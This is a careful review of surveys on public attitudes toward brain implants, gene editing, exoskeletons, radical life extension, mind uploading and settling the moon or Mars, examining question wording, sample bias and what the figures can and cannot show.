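Sampling error on the change between the two surveys is only about three points, so chance can't explain a fall of 12, but the change in wording might. Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants* calls the two descriptions "similar though not identical". The 2021 description said the chip would let people process information "far more quickly and accurately", and it no longer mentioned better concentration. Some people might well want to concentrate better without wanting to think much faster.

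The 2016 results are a reason to suspect the wording. Pew asked whether implants with different effects would be appropriate or would take technology too far. A chip that kept people at their own mental peak was considered appropriate by 47%, compared with 39% for one that took them well beyond that peak and 30% for one that took them far above any human to date. A description that sounds more powerful should therefore put some people off, even if nobody has changed their mind about chips. It should also make people expect larger benefits, and expectations about productivity and innovation did rise, although those questions changed a little too.

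The shift also appeared among groups that disagree on almost all the other questions. The share of atheists who saw the chip as no different from other self-improvement fell from 72% to 61%, while the share of white evangelical Protestants who called it meddling with nature rose from 69% to 79%. Bad publicity for technology companies could have moved both groups by about ten points, but so could a new description that all respondents read. Opinion on gene editing for babies didn't change, which makes a general turn against enhancement less likely. Both surveys found that most Americans don't want a brain chip, but they can't show that the majority grew.

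### Treatment and enhancement

In 2021, Pew also asked whether people favoured or opposed particular uses of brain chips. Most favoured using them to help paralysed people move (77%, with 8% opposed) and to treat age-related mental decline (64%). Fewer favoured using them to translate thoughts into text (32%, with 34% opposed) or to search the internet by thought (25%, with 42% opposed).

Pew found that 77% favour brain chips for paralysis, while support for chips that allow internet searches was 52 points lower. Pew asked about both uses in the same way, so this comparison is fairer than one between the 77% and the 20% who want a chip for faster thinking. The 20% figure is about what people want for themselves, whereas the 77% is about what other people should have.

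Support for turning thoughts into text may depend on whom respondents imagined using the technology. Some of Neuralink's patients already type by thinking, and everyone who had received its implant by January 2026 was severely paralysed, according to iefimerida's *Άνδρας που έλαβε το εγκεφαλικό τσιπ Neuralink του Έλον Mασκ*. Pew did not mention a patient in its question. If it had described a woman who could not speak or move her hands, support would probably have been much higher than 32%.

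The British study *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025) asked 806 adults between December 2023 and March 2024 what kind of device they would personally consider in various circumstances. A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into commands for a machine, and it can be implanted or worn on the head. If they were completely paralysed, 632 respondents (78%) would consider an implant, compared with 103 (13%) for better memory or attention and 85 (11%) for more strength or speed. Most respondents came from an online panel and the rest through the researchers' own contacts. Two-thirds were atheists and two-thirds had degrees, so the figures don't represent the British public, but the sample is unlikely to explain a 65-point gap between the same people's answers about paralysis and about memory or attention.

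The same study found that people didn't accept brain surgery just because it was a treatment. While 65% would consider an implant for Parkinson's disease and 52% for dementia, only 11% would consider one for depression and 9% for anxiety. They were no more willing to have surgery for anxiety than to improve their memory. They seem to have weighed how much they would need the device against having surgery to get it. When no surgery was required, 48% would consider a device to improve their memory or attention.

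In *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) asked 894 online workers how likely they would be to use Ceremode, a fictional brain stimulator with no side effects. Half answered about themselves and half about other people. On a five-point scale, willingness to enhance a healthy brain was about 0.4 points lower than willingness to repair an injured one. This suggests that fear of harm doesn't fully explain the preference for treatment. However, participants had read that Ceremode was in short supply, so some may have had no objection to enhancement but thought that injured people should come first. Participants were also slightly more willing to use the device on others than on themselves.

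### What an off switch changes

Of the conditions that Pew tested in 2021, being able to turn the chip's effects on and off raised acceptance the most. Of respondents, 59% said this would make widespread use more acceptable, 31% said it would make no difference and 9% said it would make it less acceptable. Not needing surgery would make chips more acceptable to 53%. "This speaks to control," Alec Tyson, one of Pew's research directors, told Fortune (2022).

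The magazine article *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) misreported the result when it said that six in ten Americans "would consider" a chip they could turn off. Pew had asked only whether a switch would make chips *more* acceptable, and someone could truthfully answer yes while still being uneasy about them. At least 39% of adults said a switch would make chips more acceptable but didn't want the chip Pew had described. It is unknown how many of them would want one with a switch.

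In 2016, only 32% of respondents said that being able to turn a brain chip on and off would make it more acceptable, and 16% said it would make it less acceptable. But 51% said the chip would be less acceptable if its effects could not be reversed.

An off switch would not address everything people feared. About half expected unwanted changes to the brain to happen a lot, and turning the chip off might stop some of those. About half also expected hackers to get at people's information a lot, but turning the chip off after a hack would not recover what was taken. If chips became widespread, 60% thought most people would feel pressured to get one, and an off switch would do little for a worker whose employer expected the chip to stay on all day.

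### Chips, genes and exoskeletons

In the 2021 survey, Pew compared the chip with two other technologies. One was editing an embryo's DNA to greatly reduce the baby's risk of serious disease. The other was a robotic exoskeleton with built-in AI, a powered frame that manual workers wear to lift heavy objects.

| | Brain chip | Gene editing for babies | Exoskeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for society | 13% | 30% | 33% |
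| Bad for society | 56% | 30% | 24% |
| Not sure | 31% | 39% | 42% |
| Would want it for themselves or their baby | 20% | 48% | 45% |
| Would not want it | 78% | 49% | 54% |
| "Meddling with nature" | 63% | 52% | 36% |

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement* reports that more than twice as many people wanted gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease as wanted a brain chip to think faster. So control probably wasn't people's main concern, because a baby can't consent to gene editing or switch it off, and may pass the change on to its own children. These features did bother people, and about half would have found the technique more acceptable if doctors used it only on consenting adults, or if later generations did not inherit the change. But avoiding serious disease is a better reason than thinking faster, and many parents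 would class gene editing with vaccination rather than enhancement.

Support for gene editing was much lower when the aim was something other than health. *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (Funk and Hefferon, 2018) reports an earlier Pew survey, from 2018, in which 72% thought it appropriate to treat a serious condition the baby would have at birth. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that follows genetics, reports that 60% of the same 2,537 people favoured editing to lower the risk of later disease, while 80% found it unacceptable for raising intelligence. In 2021, 74% opposed editing to make a baby more attractive. Parents were a little more hesitant than adults as a whole, even when the aim was health. Pew Research Center's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby's genes* (2022) found that 42% of parents with a child under 18 would want gene editing for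 health reasons for a baby of theirs, compared with 48% of all adults.

Support for exoskeletons is the best evidence that Americans don't object to enhancement as such. Pew Research Center's *Mixed views about a future with widespread use of robotic exoskeletons* reports that 79% favoured them for people with physical limitations and 77% for firefighters lifting things in an emergency. Firefighters are already healthy and stronger than most people, so their use of exoskeletons is enhancement, and it was about as popular as treatment. When the same machines would be used for recreation, where nobody needs the extra strength, support dropped to 20%, with 49% opposed.

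### Religion and meddling with nature

Pew measured religious commitment by how important religion is in a person's life and how often they attend services and pray. Among the highly committed, 81% said widespread use of brain chips would be meddling with nature, compared with 50% of those low in commitment. The highly committed were also more likely than others to say this about gene editing (72%) and exoskeletons (48%).

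Religion strengthens opposition to chips but doesn't account for most of it. Among the least religious, 44% called widespread use bad for society and 20% called it good. In 2016, Pew asked the 37% of adults who thought the implant morally unacceptable to explain why. About a fifth of them, or roughly 8% of all adults, said that it would change God's plan, and some mentioned the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation. Nearly as many said that the implant would disrupt nature, or that hackers or people in power could misuse it. Some participants in Pew's focus groups argued for enhancement on religious grounds, saying that God meant people to make the most of their abilities.

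The phrase "meddling with nature" may also exaggerate how many people hold nature sacred. Respondents had to choose between saying that the idea "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross" and saying that humans always try to better themselves and this is no different. Someone who objected to chips because only the rich would have them could express that objection only by choosing the first statement. More than a third chose it for the exoskeleton, which doesn't alter the wearer's body. Some of them may have been thinking of jobs, because 81% expected employers to need fewer workers if exoskeletons became common.

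Women were more doubtful than men about all three technologies. Only 6% of women thought widespread use of brain chips would be good for society, compared with 20% of men.

### Polls since the first Neuralink implant

In February 2024, weeks after Musk announced Neuralink's first human implant, YouGov asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain if the technology came to market. Overall, 20% said they would. The share was lowest in the United States and Britain, at 11% each, and highest in India, at 38%, followed by Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, at 35% each. YouGov surveyed only city residents in India and only people online in Indonesia, so both figures probably overstate national interest.

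YouGov's 11% for Americans is lower than Pew's 20% from 2021, but the two questions were different. Pew asked about implants that would speed up thinking. YouGov's question, as published, mentioned no benefit, and few people would consider brain surgery without knowing what it was for. The gap therefore doesn't show that interest had halved since 2021.

No large American poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover implants for healthy people. The most recent related survey is from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which expects brain devices to become a consumer market. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* reported in November 2026 that 39% of 500 American consumers were interested in brain sensing without surgery for sleep, focus or mood, and that 29% would use devices controlled by thought. The sample is small and the sponsor has an interest in a high number,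 but the 39% is not far from El-Osta's finding that 48% of respondents would consider a device without surgery for memory or attention.

### Robotic and virtual avatars in Dubai

*Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 Dubai residents, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025, about using avatars to enhance human abilities. These avatars are robots or digital figures that a person operates remotely and that can do some things on their own. An avatar needs no surgery and its operator can stop using it at any time, so it meets both conditions that made brain chips more acceptable to Americans.

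Respondents read 16 ways of using avatars and said whether each belonged in their ideal future Dubai. Speaking with people in other languages came first, with 77.5% agreeing, followed by new ways of learning or reasoning (68.7%) and serving as an extra body for people with reduced mobility (64.5%). Six uses had less than majority support:

| Use of avatars | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Staying underwater for long periods | 47.7% |
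| Controlling several avatars to escape the limits of one body | 44.7% |
| Changing one's appearance, including to non-human forms | 42.3% |
| Flying | 42.0% |
| Taking on new identities and becoming someone different | 40.8% |
| Becoming immortal by transferring consciousness to the avatar | 34.9% |

Opponents of immortality (35.2%) were about as numerous as its supporters.

Medical uses had the most support in the American and British surveys, but not in this one. Treating phobias and other mental health problems had 52.4% agreement and distracting patients from pain during operations had 50.2%, both below gaining new senses (58.1%) and about level with having extra arms, legs or tails (52.7%). Perhaps people are more open to non-medical uses of a technology when it doesn't require surgery. But the top score may reflect a liking for translation more than for avatars, since phones already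 translate languages and the city has residents of some 200 nationalities.

The averages don't describe Dubai as a whole. Aymerich-Franch and colleagues set quotas so that each of six communities made up about a sixth of the sample, although people from South Asia are nearly 60% of the country's population. Half the respondents were women, although more than two-thirds of the emirate's population is male. The survey was in English, and 85% of respondents had a positive view of robots. It was funded by the Dubai Future Foundation and a Japanese government research programme, which both support work on avatars. The format also encouraged people to agree, but at most 34.9% can have agreed with everything, because only that share accepted immortality.

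### Becoming a cyborg

Americans favour brain implants for paralysed people by 77% to 8%. A person with such an implant is a cyborg, so most Americans do not object to cyborgs as such. Hundreds of thousands of deaf people already have cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the hearing nerve.

Some people object to the implant itself, not only to certain uses of it. In 2021, Pew asked how people would feel about unspecified techniques that let some people process information far more quickly and accurately, and 47% were excited. That is similar to the 53% in the Future of Life Institute's survey who called expanding human capabilities a good reason to build superhuman AI. When Pew said the same benefit would come from a chip in the brain, 20% wanted it. At least 27% of adults therefore liked the purpose but did not want the implant.

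Most people reject brain surgery for a benefit they can do without. Polls on devices that don't require surgery suggest that interest in enhancement would rise a good deal, though probably not to a majority, if Neuralink's implant became as easy to put on and take off as a pair of glasses. Pew quotes the company's mission to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs today and unlock human potential tomorrow", and the public supports the first part, helping people with unmet medical needs.

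Americans were more likely to say that widespread use of brain chips for faster thinking would be bad for society (56%) than good (13%), but it is unclear whether they would ban the chips. When Pew asked about regulating them, 50% worried more that the government would not go far enough and 47% that it would go too far.

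## Longer lives and mind uploading

Americans are wary of much longer lives, though less so than of brain chips. In a national telephone survey of 2,012 adults in March and April 2013, 38% said they would want medical treatment that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, and 56% said they would not (Pew Research Center, *Living to 120 and Beyond*, 2013).

The interviewers explained that life expectancy was about 80 and that some people think new treatments will let the average person live "decades longer, to at least 120 years old". They did not describe the treatments, which don't exist, or promise good health. Since 54% of respondents had never heard of the idea, many answers were first reactions.

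51% thought such treatments would be bad for society and 41% thought they would be good. Pew also read out statements about the consequences.

| Statement about the treatments | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who wants them should be able to get them | 79% | 19% |
| Only wealthy people would have access | 66% | 33% |
| Longer lives would strain natural resources | 66% | 31% |
| Scientists would offer them before fully understanding the health effects | 66% | 32% |
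| They would be fundamentally unnatural | 58% | 37% |
| The economy would be more productive because people could work longer | 44% | 53% |

At least 30% of adults must have thought both that the treatments would be bad for society and that everyone who wanted them should have them. Some may have meant only that the rich shouldn't get them first, and a statement about fairness is easy to agree with. Still, this overlap is a reason not to read the 51% as support for a ban.

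Most people's own wishes matched their view of what was good for society. However, 13% of those who thought the treatments would be bad for society (about 7% of all adults) wanted them anyway, and about 10% of adults thought the treatments would be good for society but did not want them.

### Why people think others want it more

In the survey, 38% of Americans said they wanted the treatments for themselves, but 68% thought most people would want them. If respondents described their own wishes accurately, the 68% were mistaken.

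People may have been embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they wanted an extra forty years, especially if they expected only the rich to get them, but not embarrassed to say that other people wanted them. In that case, more than 38% were really interested. Or people may overestimate how much others fear death, and the 38% is about right. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, proposed checking whether people expect others to be healthier than themselves in those extra years. Pew's survey can't show which explanation is right, because it didn't ask people for their reasons.

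### The ages people name

Before mentioning life extension, Pew's interviewers asked people how long they would like to live. The median answer was 90, and only 9% named an age above 100. Yet 38% later said they would want treatment to live to at least 120. Even if the 38% included everyone who had named a higher age or no age, at least about a fifth of adults must have named 100 or less and then said they would want the treatment.

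They were probably picturing old age as it is now when they answered the first question. The answers by age fit this explanation. Adults under 30 named a lower ideal age (a median of 85) than older people did, but they were more likely than people over 65 to want the treatments (40% compared with 31%).

Pew asked 8,750 adults a similar question in September 2025. The median was again 90, and 11% named an age above 100. The average fell from 103 to 91, probably because of a change in the form rather than a loss of interest in long life. The 2025 form accepted no age above 200, while the 2013 question had no such limit. If one person in a hundred answers 1,000, the average rises by about nine years but the median hardly changes.

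Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) also found that the groups with the shortest life expectancies wanted to live the longest. Black Americans, whose life expectancy at birth is 74, wanted to reach 95 on average, while Asian Americans, whose life expectancy is 85, wanted to reach 85. Men wanted to live five years longer than women, although men's life expectancy is about five years shorter.

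Far more people agree that they want to live forever than give a very high age when asked how long they want to live. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, an article on the longevity advocacy site Lifespan.io, reports a YouGov poll in which one in five Americans agreed with the statement "I want to live forever". Only 5% of Pew's respondents in 2025 named an age above 120. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may explain much of the gap, and a single poll can't support the title's claim that the desire is increasing.

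### What a promise of good health changes

Americans under 65 who worry about old age rarely give death as the reason. Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults in this age group who were at least somewhat worried about life in their 70s and beyond to say why. Money came up most often (28%), followed by physical decline (24%) and loneliness or relationships (16%). Only 3% mentioned death. For people with these worries, living forty years longer could mean a longer period of frailty and financial strain.

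Donner and colleagues tested how much of the reluctance comes from fear of frailty. They asked 1,000 people online whether they would like to live to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely. When only their mind or only their body would stay youthful, 65% chose to live to 85. When both would, 20% chose 85 and 42% chose to live indefinitely.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of promising good health. Ordinary survey questions don't specify how healthy people would be, but here the alternative to full health was certain decline of either mind or body. The survey also offered no age between 85 and 120. In Pew's 2013 survey, about half of adults named an age from 81 to 100. Someone who wanted to live to 100 would have had to choose 85 or 120 in this survey, and good health is an obvious reason to choose 120.

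Donner and colleagues ran a second survey of 1,500 people, which gives a better estimate. 74% wanted to live to 120 or longer if their health was guaranteed, compared with 57% without the guarantee. The guarantee therefore added 17 points, a substantial effect but well short of the "order of magnitude" in the paper's summary.

Even the 57% is far above Pew's 38%. Donner and colleagues asked only about years of life. Pew asked about medical treatments, which most of its respondents expected scientists to offer too early. People may also admit to wanting a very long life more readily on a web form than to an interviewer. Donner and colleagues cite a Canadian survey with a result close to theirs, in which 59% of 1,231 people wished to live to 120, the highest age offered.

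Donner and colleagues argued that the American government spends far too little on ageing research, and one of them belonged to a group called the Health Extension Foundation. They also suggested that the 51% of Pew's respondents who thought life extension bad for society might change their minds if the extra years were healthy. Some probably would, since healthy people of 100 could work and would need less care. But good health would not make the treatments cheaper or ease the strain that two-thirds of respondents expected longer lives to put on natural resources.

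Even when promised good health, most people in the first survey turned down an unlimited life, and a quarter of respondents in the second didn't want to reach 120.

### The scientist who uploads himself

Mind uploading would go further than any treatment for ageing, because the person would carry on without a body. Michael Laakasuo's research group at the University of Helsinki has studied who finds this morally acceptable. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants.

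Participants read a short story based on an idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one and copy the workings of each into a computer. When the machines finish, they shut down, his body falls limp to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer. The story assumes that the upload works and that the man in the computer is the same man, which many philosophers would dispute.

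Participants then rated nine or ten statements about what he had done, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements included "There was nothing wrong with the scientist's actions" and "The scientist should be punished for what he did". The researchers averaged the ratings into one approval score. This score measures how people judge a man who uploads himself, and someone could approve without wanting to do the same.

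The researchers also varied the story. In one study the scientist moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In another he swallowed the machines in a capsule, so that disgust at the needle couldn't affect the result. Versions of that second story differed in whether his heart kept beating or stopped, and in whether they described how he felt afterwards. None of these variations had a statistically significant effect.

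Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people object to the transfer itself, not to where the mind ends up. Their evidence is weak because only about 40 people read each version of the first story. If the readers' scores varied as much as those in the researchers' later work, a difference of 0.6 points between two versions could have gone undetected.

### Purity, disgust and science fiction

The researchers found clearer differences between kinds of people. They used regression, which estimates how approval changes with one trait while the others stay constant. A coefficient of −0.2 means that a person who scores one point higher on a trait than someone otherwise alike is expected to have an approval score 0.2 points lower.

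| Participants | Purity values | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 American online workers | −0.25 | – | +0.10 |
| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | −0.27 | – | +0.24 |
| 221 visitors to the same library | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 |
| 303 Finnish students | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 |

The first study scored disapproval, so its signs are reversed here. A dash means that the final analysis did not include the trait.

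People with strong purity values agree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". The sexual disgust scale measures how disgusting people find things like overhearing strangers having sex. Disgust at germs and dirt did not predict condemnation. Religious Americans were more likely to condemn the upload, but among Finns religion made no difference after the researchers accounted for moral values.

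A plausible reason science fiction fans approved is that reading about uploaded minds had made the idea familiar and less shocking. But people who already like such ideas also choose to read science fiction, and none of these studies can distinguish between the two explanations.

The link with sexual disgust is harder to explain. The university's press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), suggests one explanation, that uploaded minds could reproduce by copying themselves, which would make sex obsolete. Few participants can have thought that far ahead. Laakasuo later told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group had found the link "over and over again" and still could not make sense of it.

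The paper also concludes that people don't see uploading as a kind of suicide, because those who condemned suicide approved of uploading more. But higher scores on the suicide scale went with greater approval of uploading, and the paper describes higher scores as meaning greater acceptance of suicide. Unless the researchers reversed the scale before analysing it, their result means the opposite of what they concluded. The link also disappeared once they accounted for moral values.

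### Do manipulative people approve more?

Some AI risk researchers worry that ruthless people would be the most eager to upload themselves, and might then use their new abilities to dominate everyone else. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this idea on 1,007 English speakers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

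The researchers had predicted that psychopathy would be associated with approval, but that link was weak and disappeared when they adjusted their statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative outlook, and this link held up. The second finding is therefore exploratory and needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

The correlation between Machiavellianism and approval of mind uploading was small, at 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 56% of the more Machiavellian half of the sample would be above the median in approval, compared with 44% of the other half. Approval was more strongly correlated with sexual disgust (−0.32) and with willingness to harm one person to save several (0.26).

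The story itself may explain part of the link between being manipulative and approving of the upload. In the 2021 version, the scientist uploads himself partly because getting permission to experiment on humans would take too long, and manipulative people may object less to his going ahead without it. Approving of his decision is also very different from planning to upload oneself first and take over, so the study only slightly supports the original worry.

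### Belief in a soul and a life that matters

The same 1,007 people also answered questions about death and the meaning of their lives. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) analysed those answers in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, again without registering a prediction in advance.

| Belief about life after death | People | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing survives death | 298 | 4.58 |
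| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| The conscious personality survives | 340 | 3.91 |

Believers were 0.67 points less approving than non-believers, but their average was still close to the middle of the scale.

People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of mattering went with about 0.2 points less approval (correlation −0.19). The researchers report that the effect was strongest among people uncertain about an afterlife, but the difference between the estimate for that group (−0.28) and the one for non-believers (−0.18) could easily be due to chance.

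People who expect an afterlife may disapprove of mind uploading because a man deliberately leaving his body could look like suicide, or like taking a decision that belongs to God. The researchers doubted that believers disapprove because they have no need of a technological afterlife, pointing out that people who don't need glasses do not condemn those who wear them. Pew's 2013 survey also casts doubt on that explanation, since Americans who believed in life after death were slightly more likely than non-believers to call radical life extension good for society (43% compared with 37%). This suggests that believers don't object to extra years as such.

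### Why there is no percentage

None of the Helsinki studies can show what share of the public approves of mind uploading. Their participants were paid online volunteers, students who answered an email, and library visitors who approached a desk with a sign seeking volunteers for psychological research. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledged that such people are probably more curious and open-minded than average.

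This matters more for overall figures than for comparisons between groups. If volunteers of every kind approve half a point more than other people, the gap between believers and non-believers stays the same, but the sample average is half a point too high.

The Prolific sample was unusually secular. Only 34% believed that the personality survives death, whereas 70% of Americans told Pew in 2013 that they believed in life after death. Weighting the three groups to match Pew's survey lowers average approval only from 4.2 to 4.1. But this corrects only for that belief. The volunteers may also differ from the public in their interest in science fiction, which predicted approval in all four of the 2018 studies.

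Laakasuo and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the wish for immortality might be "even more widely shared than previously imagined". Their evidence was that people who feared death more were somewhat more approving of mind uploading, but this doesn't show how many people want to be immortal. In the Dubai survey about avatars, which asked directly about becoming immortal by transferring one's consciousness, about a third of respondents were in favour.

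## Going to space and living there

Most Americans who have an opinion support sending astronauts to Mars. Few would move off Earth themselves, and more Americans call a moon colony a bad idea than a good one. Pollsters have asked about human spaceflight and its cost since the 1960s, but much less often about settlement.

### Sending astronauts to Mars

CBS News (2025) and YouGov asked 2,404 adults in June 2025 whether they favoured "the United States sending astronauts to explore Mars"; 65% did and 35% were opposed. YouGov asked 1,105 adult citizens almost the same question in April 2026, days after the crew of NASA's Artemis II mission flew around the moon. According to YouGov's *Space and Aliens* (2026), only 52% were in favour.

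The 13-point drop, from 65% in favour in 2025 to 52% ten months later, may not mean that support fell, because only the second survey let people say they were not sure, and 29% did. Only 19% were opposed. Among those who took a side, 73% were in favour in 2026, compared with 65% in 2025, so support could just as well have risen. Opinion had hardly changed since July 2021, when YouGov also asked about Mars. Astralytical's *Rising Favorability for Red Planet Exploration?*, a review of Mars polls by a space consultancy, reports that 53% were in favour then, 19% opposed and 28% unsure.

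Mentioning money makes a bigger difference. In June 2019, 76% of adults in a CBS News poll favoured sending astronauts to explore Mars, according to the polling archive PollingReport. In the same month, Gallup (2019) found 53% in favour of trying to land an astronaut there, but its question, as Astralytical quotes it, was about "setting aside money" for the project.

### What the word "billions" does

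While Artemis II was in flight, Ipsos (2026) asked a probability sample of 1,021 adults whether the benefits of NASA sending people into space were worth the costs. 62% said they were and 34% said they were not. A week later, YouGov found that 48% thought space missions were a good use of taxpayer money and 30% did not. Among people who gave an opinion, the results were similar, with 65% in favour in the Ipsos poll and 62% in the YouGov poll.

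Neither question gave an amount of money. *Billions and Billions?* (Welch, 2004) reports Gallup results from December 2003 for two wordings, one of which did. Asked about "a new U.S. space program to send astronauts to the moon", 53% were in favour and 45% opposed. Asked about "the U.S. government spending billions of dollars to send astronauts to the moon", 31% were in favour and 67% opposed. Support was 22 points lower with the second wording, though perhaps not only because it mentioned billions, since it also replaced "space program" with "government spending".

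A month later, Ipsos tested a different change of wording in its *Space Study* (2004) for the Associated Press. A permanent station on the moon was favoured by 48% of respondents who read that "the United States" was considering it, and by 43% of those who read that "the Bush administration" was. Each half of the sample had only about 500 people, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

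Of Gallup's two versions, the one with "billions" is better in one way, because a moon programme does cost billions and people should know that before they judge it. But few people know how much a billion dollars is to a government. NASA's annual budget at the time was $15.4 billion, according to SpaceDaily, which was less than 1% of federal spending. Giving an exact figure doesn't necessarily help either. NASA later wanted an extra $1.6 billion to send astronauts to the moon again, or about $5 per American. In a June 2019 CBS News poll, 71% favoured sending them, but 52% said that the $1.6 billion would be better spent on something else, so at least 23% of adults must have given both answers.

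Australians showed the same difficulty with public money in the United States Studies Centre's *Looking up from Down Under in 2025* (2025), an online survey of 1,500 adults that Australia's space industry association helped to fund. When asked what share of government research funding for science and technology should go to space, about two-thirds of respondents chose a figure between 11% and 60%. But space came tenth out of eleven when the same people picked the industries most important for Australia to develop, so they can't have meant that it should get a third of the research money.

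On spending in general, 26% of Australians thought their country spent too little on space, 9% thought it spent too much, 29% were content and 36% didn't know. Three times as many people wanted to spend more as wanted to spend less, which the researchers' summary emphasises, but the largest group had no view.

Rivalry with China increases support for going to space, whereas cost reduces it. After Ipsos told people that China and Russia planned to establish a presence on the moon, 59% called a long-term American presence there strategically important. *The Next Frontier*, a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American voters by the research and public affairs firm Global Strategy Group, used stronger wording. In that survey, 76% agreed that the United States could not allow countries like China or Russia to surpass it in space, "even if that means spending more money". But 58% also said that the country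 should focus on solving problems on Earth before investing heavily in space. At least a third of voters therefore wanted both to spend more to stay ahead and to hold back until things were better at home. Some of them were probably just agreeing with the statement about China, because that question asked for agreement and offered no opposing view, unlike the question about problems on Earth.

### From 39% in 1970 to 64% in 2019

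Americans approve of the Apollo moon landings much more now than they did at the time. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Would you go to the moon?*, reviewed almost 80 years of polls. In a 1970 Harris poll, a year after the first landing, only 39% thought the costs of the space programme were justified. The share was 41% in a 1979 poll and 64% in a 2019 Gallup poll. *Artemis II hit Taylor Swift levels of fame. Now what?* (2026), by the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, also puts approval of Apollo at around 40% during the missions.

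Those figures come from three different pollsters, so differences in their questions could explain some of the rise. Gallup's own series is more reliable for comparison. Gallup repeatedly asked whether the space programme had brought enough benefits to justify its costs, and the share who said yes rose from 46% in 1994 to 55% in 1999 and 64% in 2019. So there was a real rise, at least over those 25 years.

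One plausible cause is that NASA's share of federal spending fell, from about 2% in 1970 to about 0.5% in 2019. Welch suggested that the economy mattered, since 1994 came soon after a recession and 1999 was during a boom.

Older generations also died and younger ones replaced them. Gallup's figures on landing an astronaut on Mars, broken down by age, fit this explanation well:

| Age | In favour, 1999 | In favour, 2019 |
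|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 59% | 65% |
| 30–49 | 46% | 54% |
| 50–64 | 35% | 48% |
| 65 and over | 21% | 46% |
| All adults | 43% | 53% |

Support among people over 65 more than doubled between 1999 and 2019, but by 2019 the group was mostly made up of different people. Those aged 30 to 49 in 1999 were 50 to 69 in 2019, and support in the age groups they had moved into was 46% to 48%, almost the same as theirs had been 20 years before. If younger people keep their views as they age, support should continue to rise slowly. In the 2025 CBS News poll, 75% of adults under 30 favoured sending astronauts to Mars, compared with 56% of those over 65.

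Advocates of settlement can take some comfort from Apollo. In 2025, 77% of Americans thought the effort to land men on the moon had been worth it, so a project that most people think too expensive can later become a source of pride. But they were judging a success that most of them hadn't paid for. People might judge a Mars colony very differently fifty years later if it ran out of money or its settlers died. Deaths alone don't seem to end support for human spaceflight, though. In January 2004, less than a year after seven astronauts died in a space shuttle, 73% of Americans told Associated Press pollsters that the country should keep sending people into space.

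### Asteroids before astronauts

People can support a Mars mission and still think that NASA has better things to do. Kennedy and Tyson (2023), in *Americans’ Views of Space*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 10,329 adults, a probability sample, who rated nine possible goals for NASA. These are six of them:

| Goal for NASA | Top priority, 2018 | Top priority, 2023 | Not too important, or NASA should not do it, 2023 |
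|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor asteroids that could hit Earth | 62% | 60% | 9% |
| Monitor Earth's climate | 63% | 50% | 15% |
| Basic research on space | 47% | 40% | 13% |
| Search for life and for planets that could support it | 31% | 16% | 39% |
| Send astronauts to the moon | 13% | 12% | 41% |
| Send astronauts to Mars | 18% | 11% | 43% |

The fall for Mars doesn't show that people had turned against it in particular, since almost every goal lost ground.

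Ipsos reported in 2026 that 59% thought it important for the United States to land astronauts on Mars. Pew's result was close, at 56%, with 11% calling Mars a top priority and 45% calling it an important but lower one. Most of the support in the Ipsos poll was lukewarm too, with 36% choosing "somewhat important" and only 23% choosing a higher rating. Exploring the solar system with telescopes and robots was important to 83%.

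Pew found that most Americans put a high priority on preventing an asteroid strike, while few put a high priority on sending people to Mars. Yet an asteroid warning system and Musk's proposed city on Mars are both partly meant to save civilisation from a catastrophe. Pew didn't ask about settling Mars as a backup for the species, so we don't know whether respondents had considered that argument and rejected it, or had never heard it.

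### Living on the moon or Mars

YouGov's April 2026 survey is the best recent source on settlement because the same people answered questions about exploring, visiting and living in space. While 67% favoured sending astronauts to the moon, only 26% thought a colony there was a good idea, 35% thought it was a bad idea and 39% weren't sure. At least 41% of respondents therefore favoured sending astronauts but did not call a colony a good idea.

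Willingness to go depends on whether one gets to come back.

| Question | Year | Would | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the moon, with a guarantee of safe return | 2026 | 47% | 39% |
| Live in a colony on Mars, with a guarantee of a safe trip | 2021 | 25% | 62% |
| Live in a colony on the moon | 2026 | 19% | 68% |
| Live in space permanently, on the moon or another planet, if affordable | 2026 | 15% | 66% |

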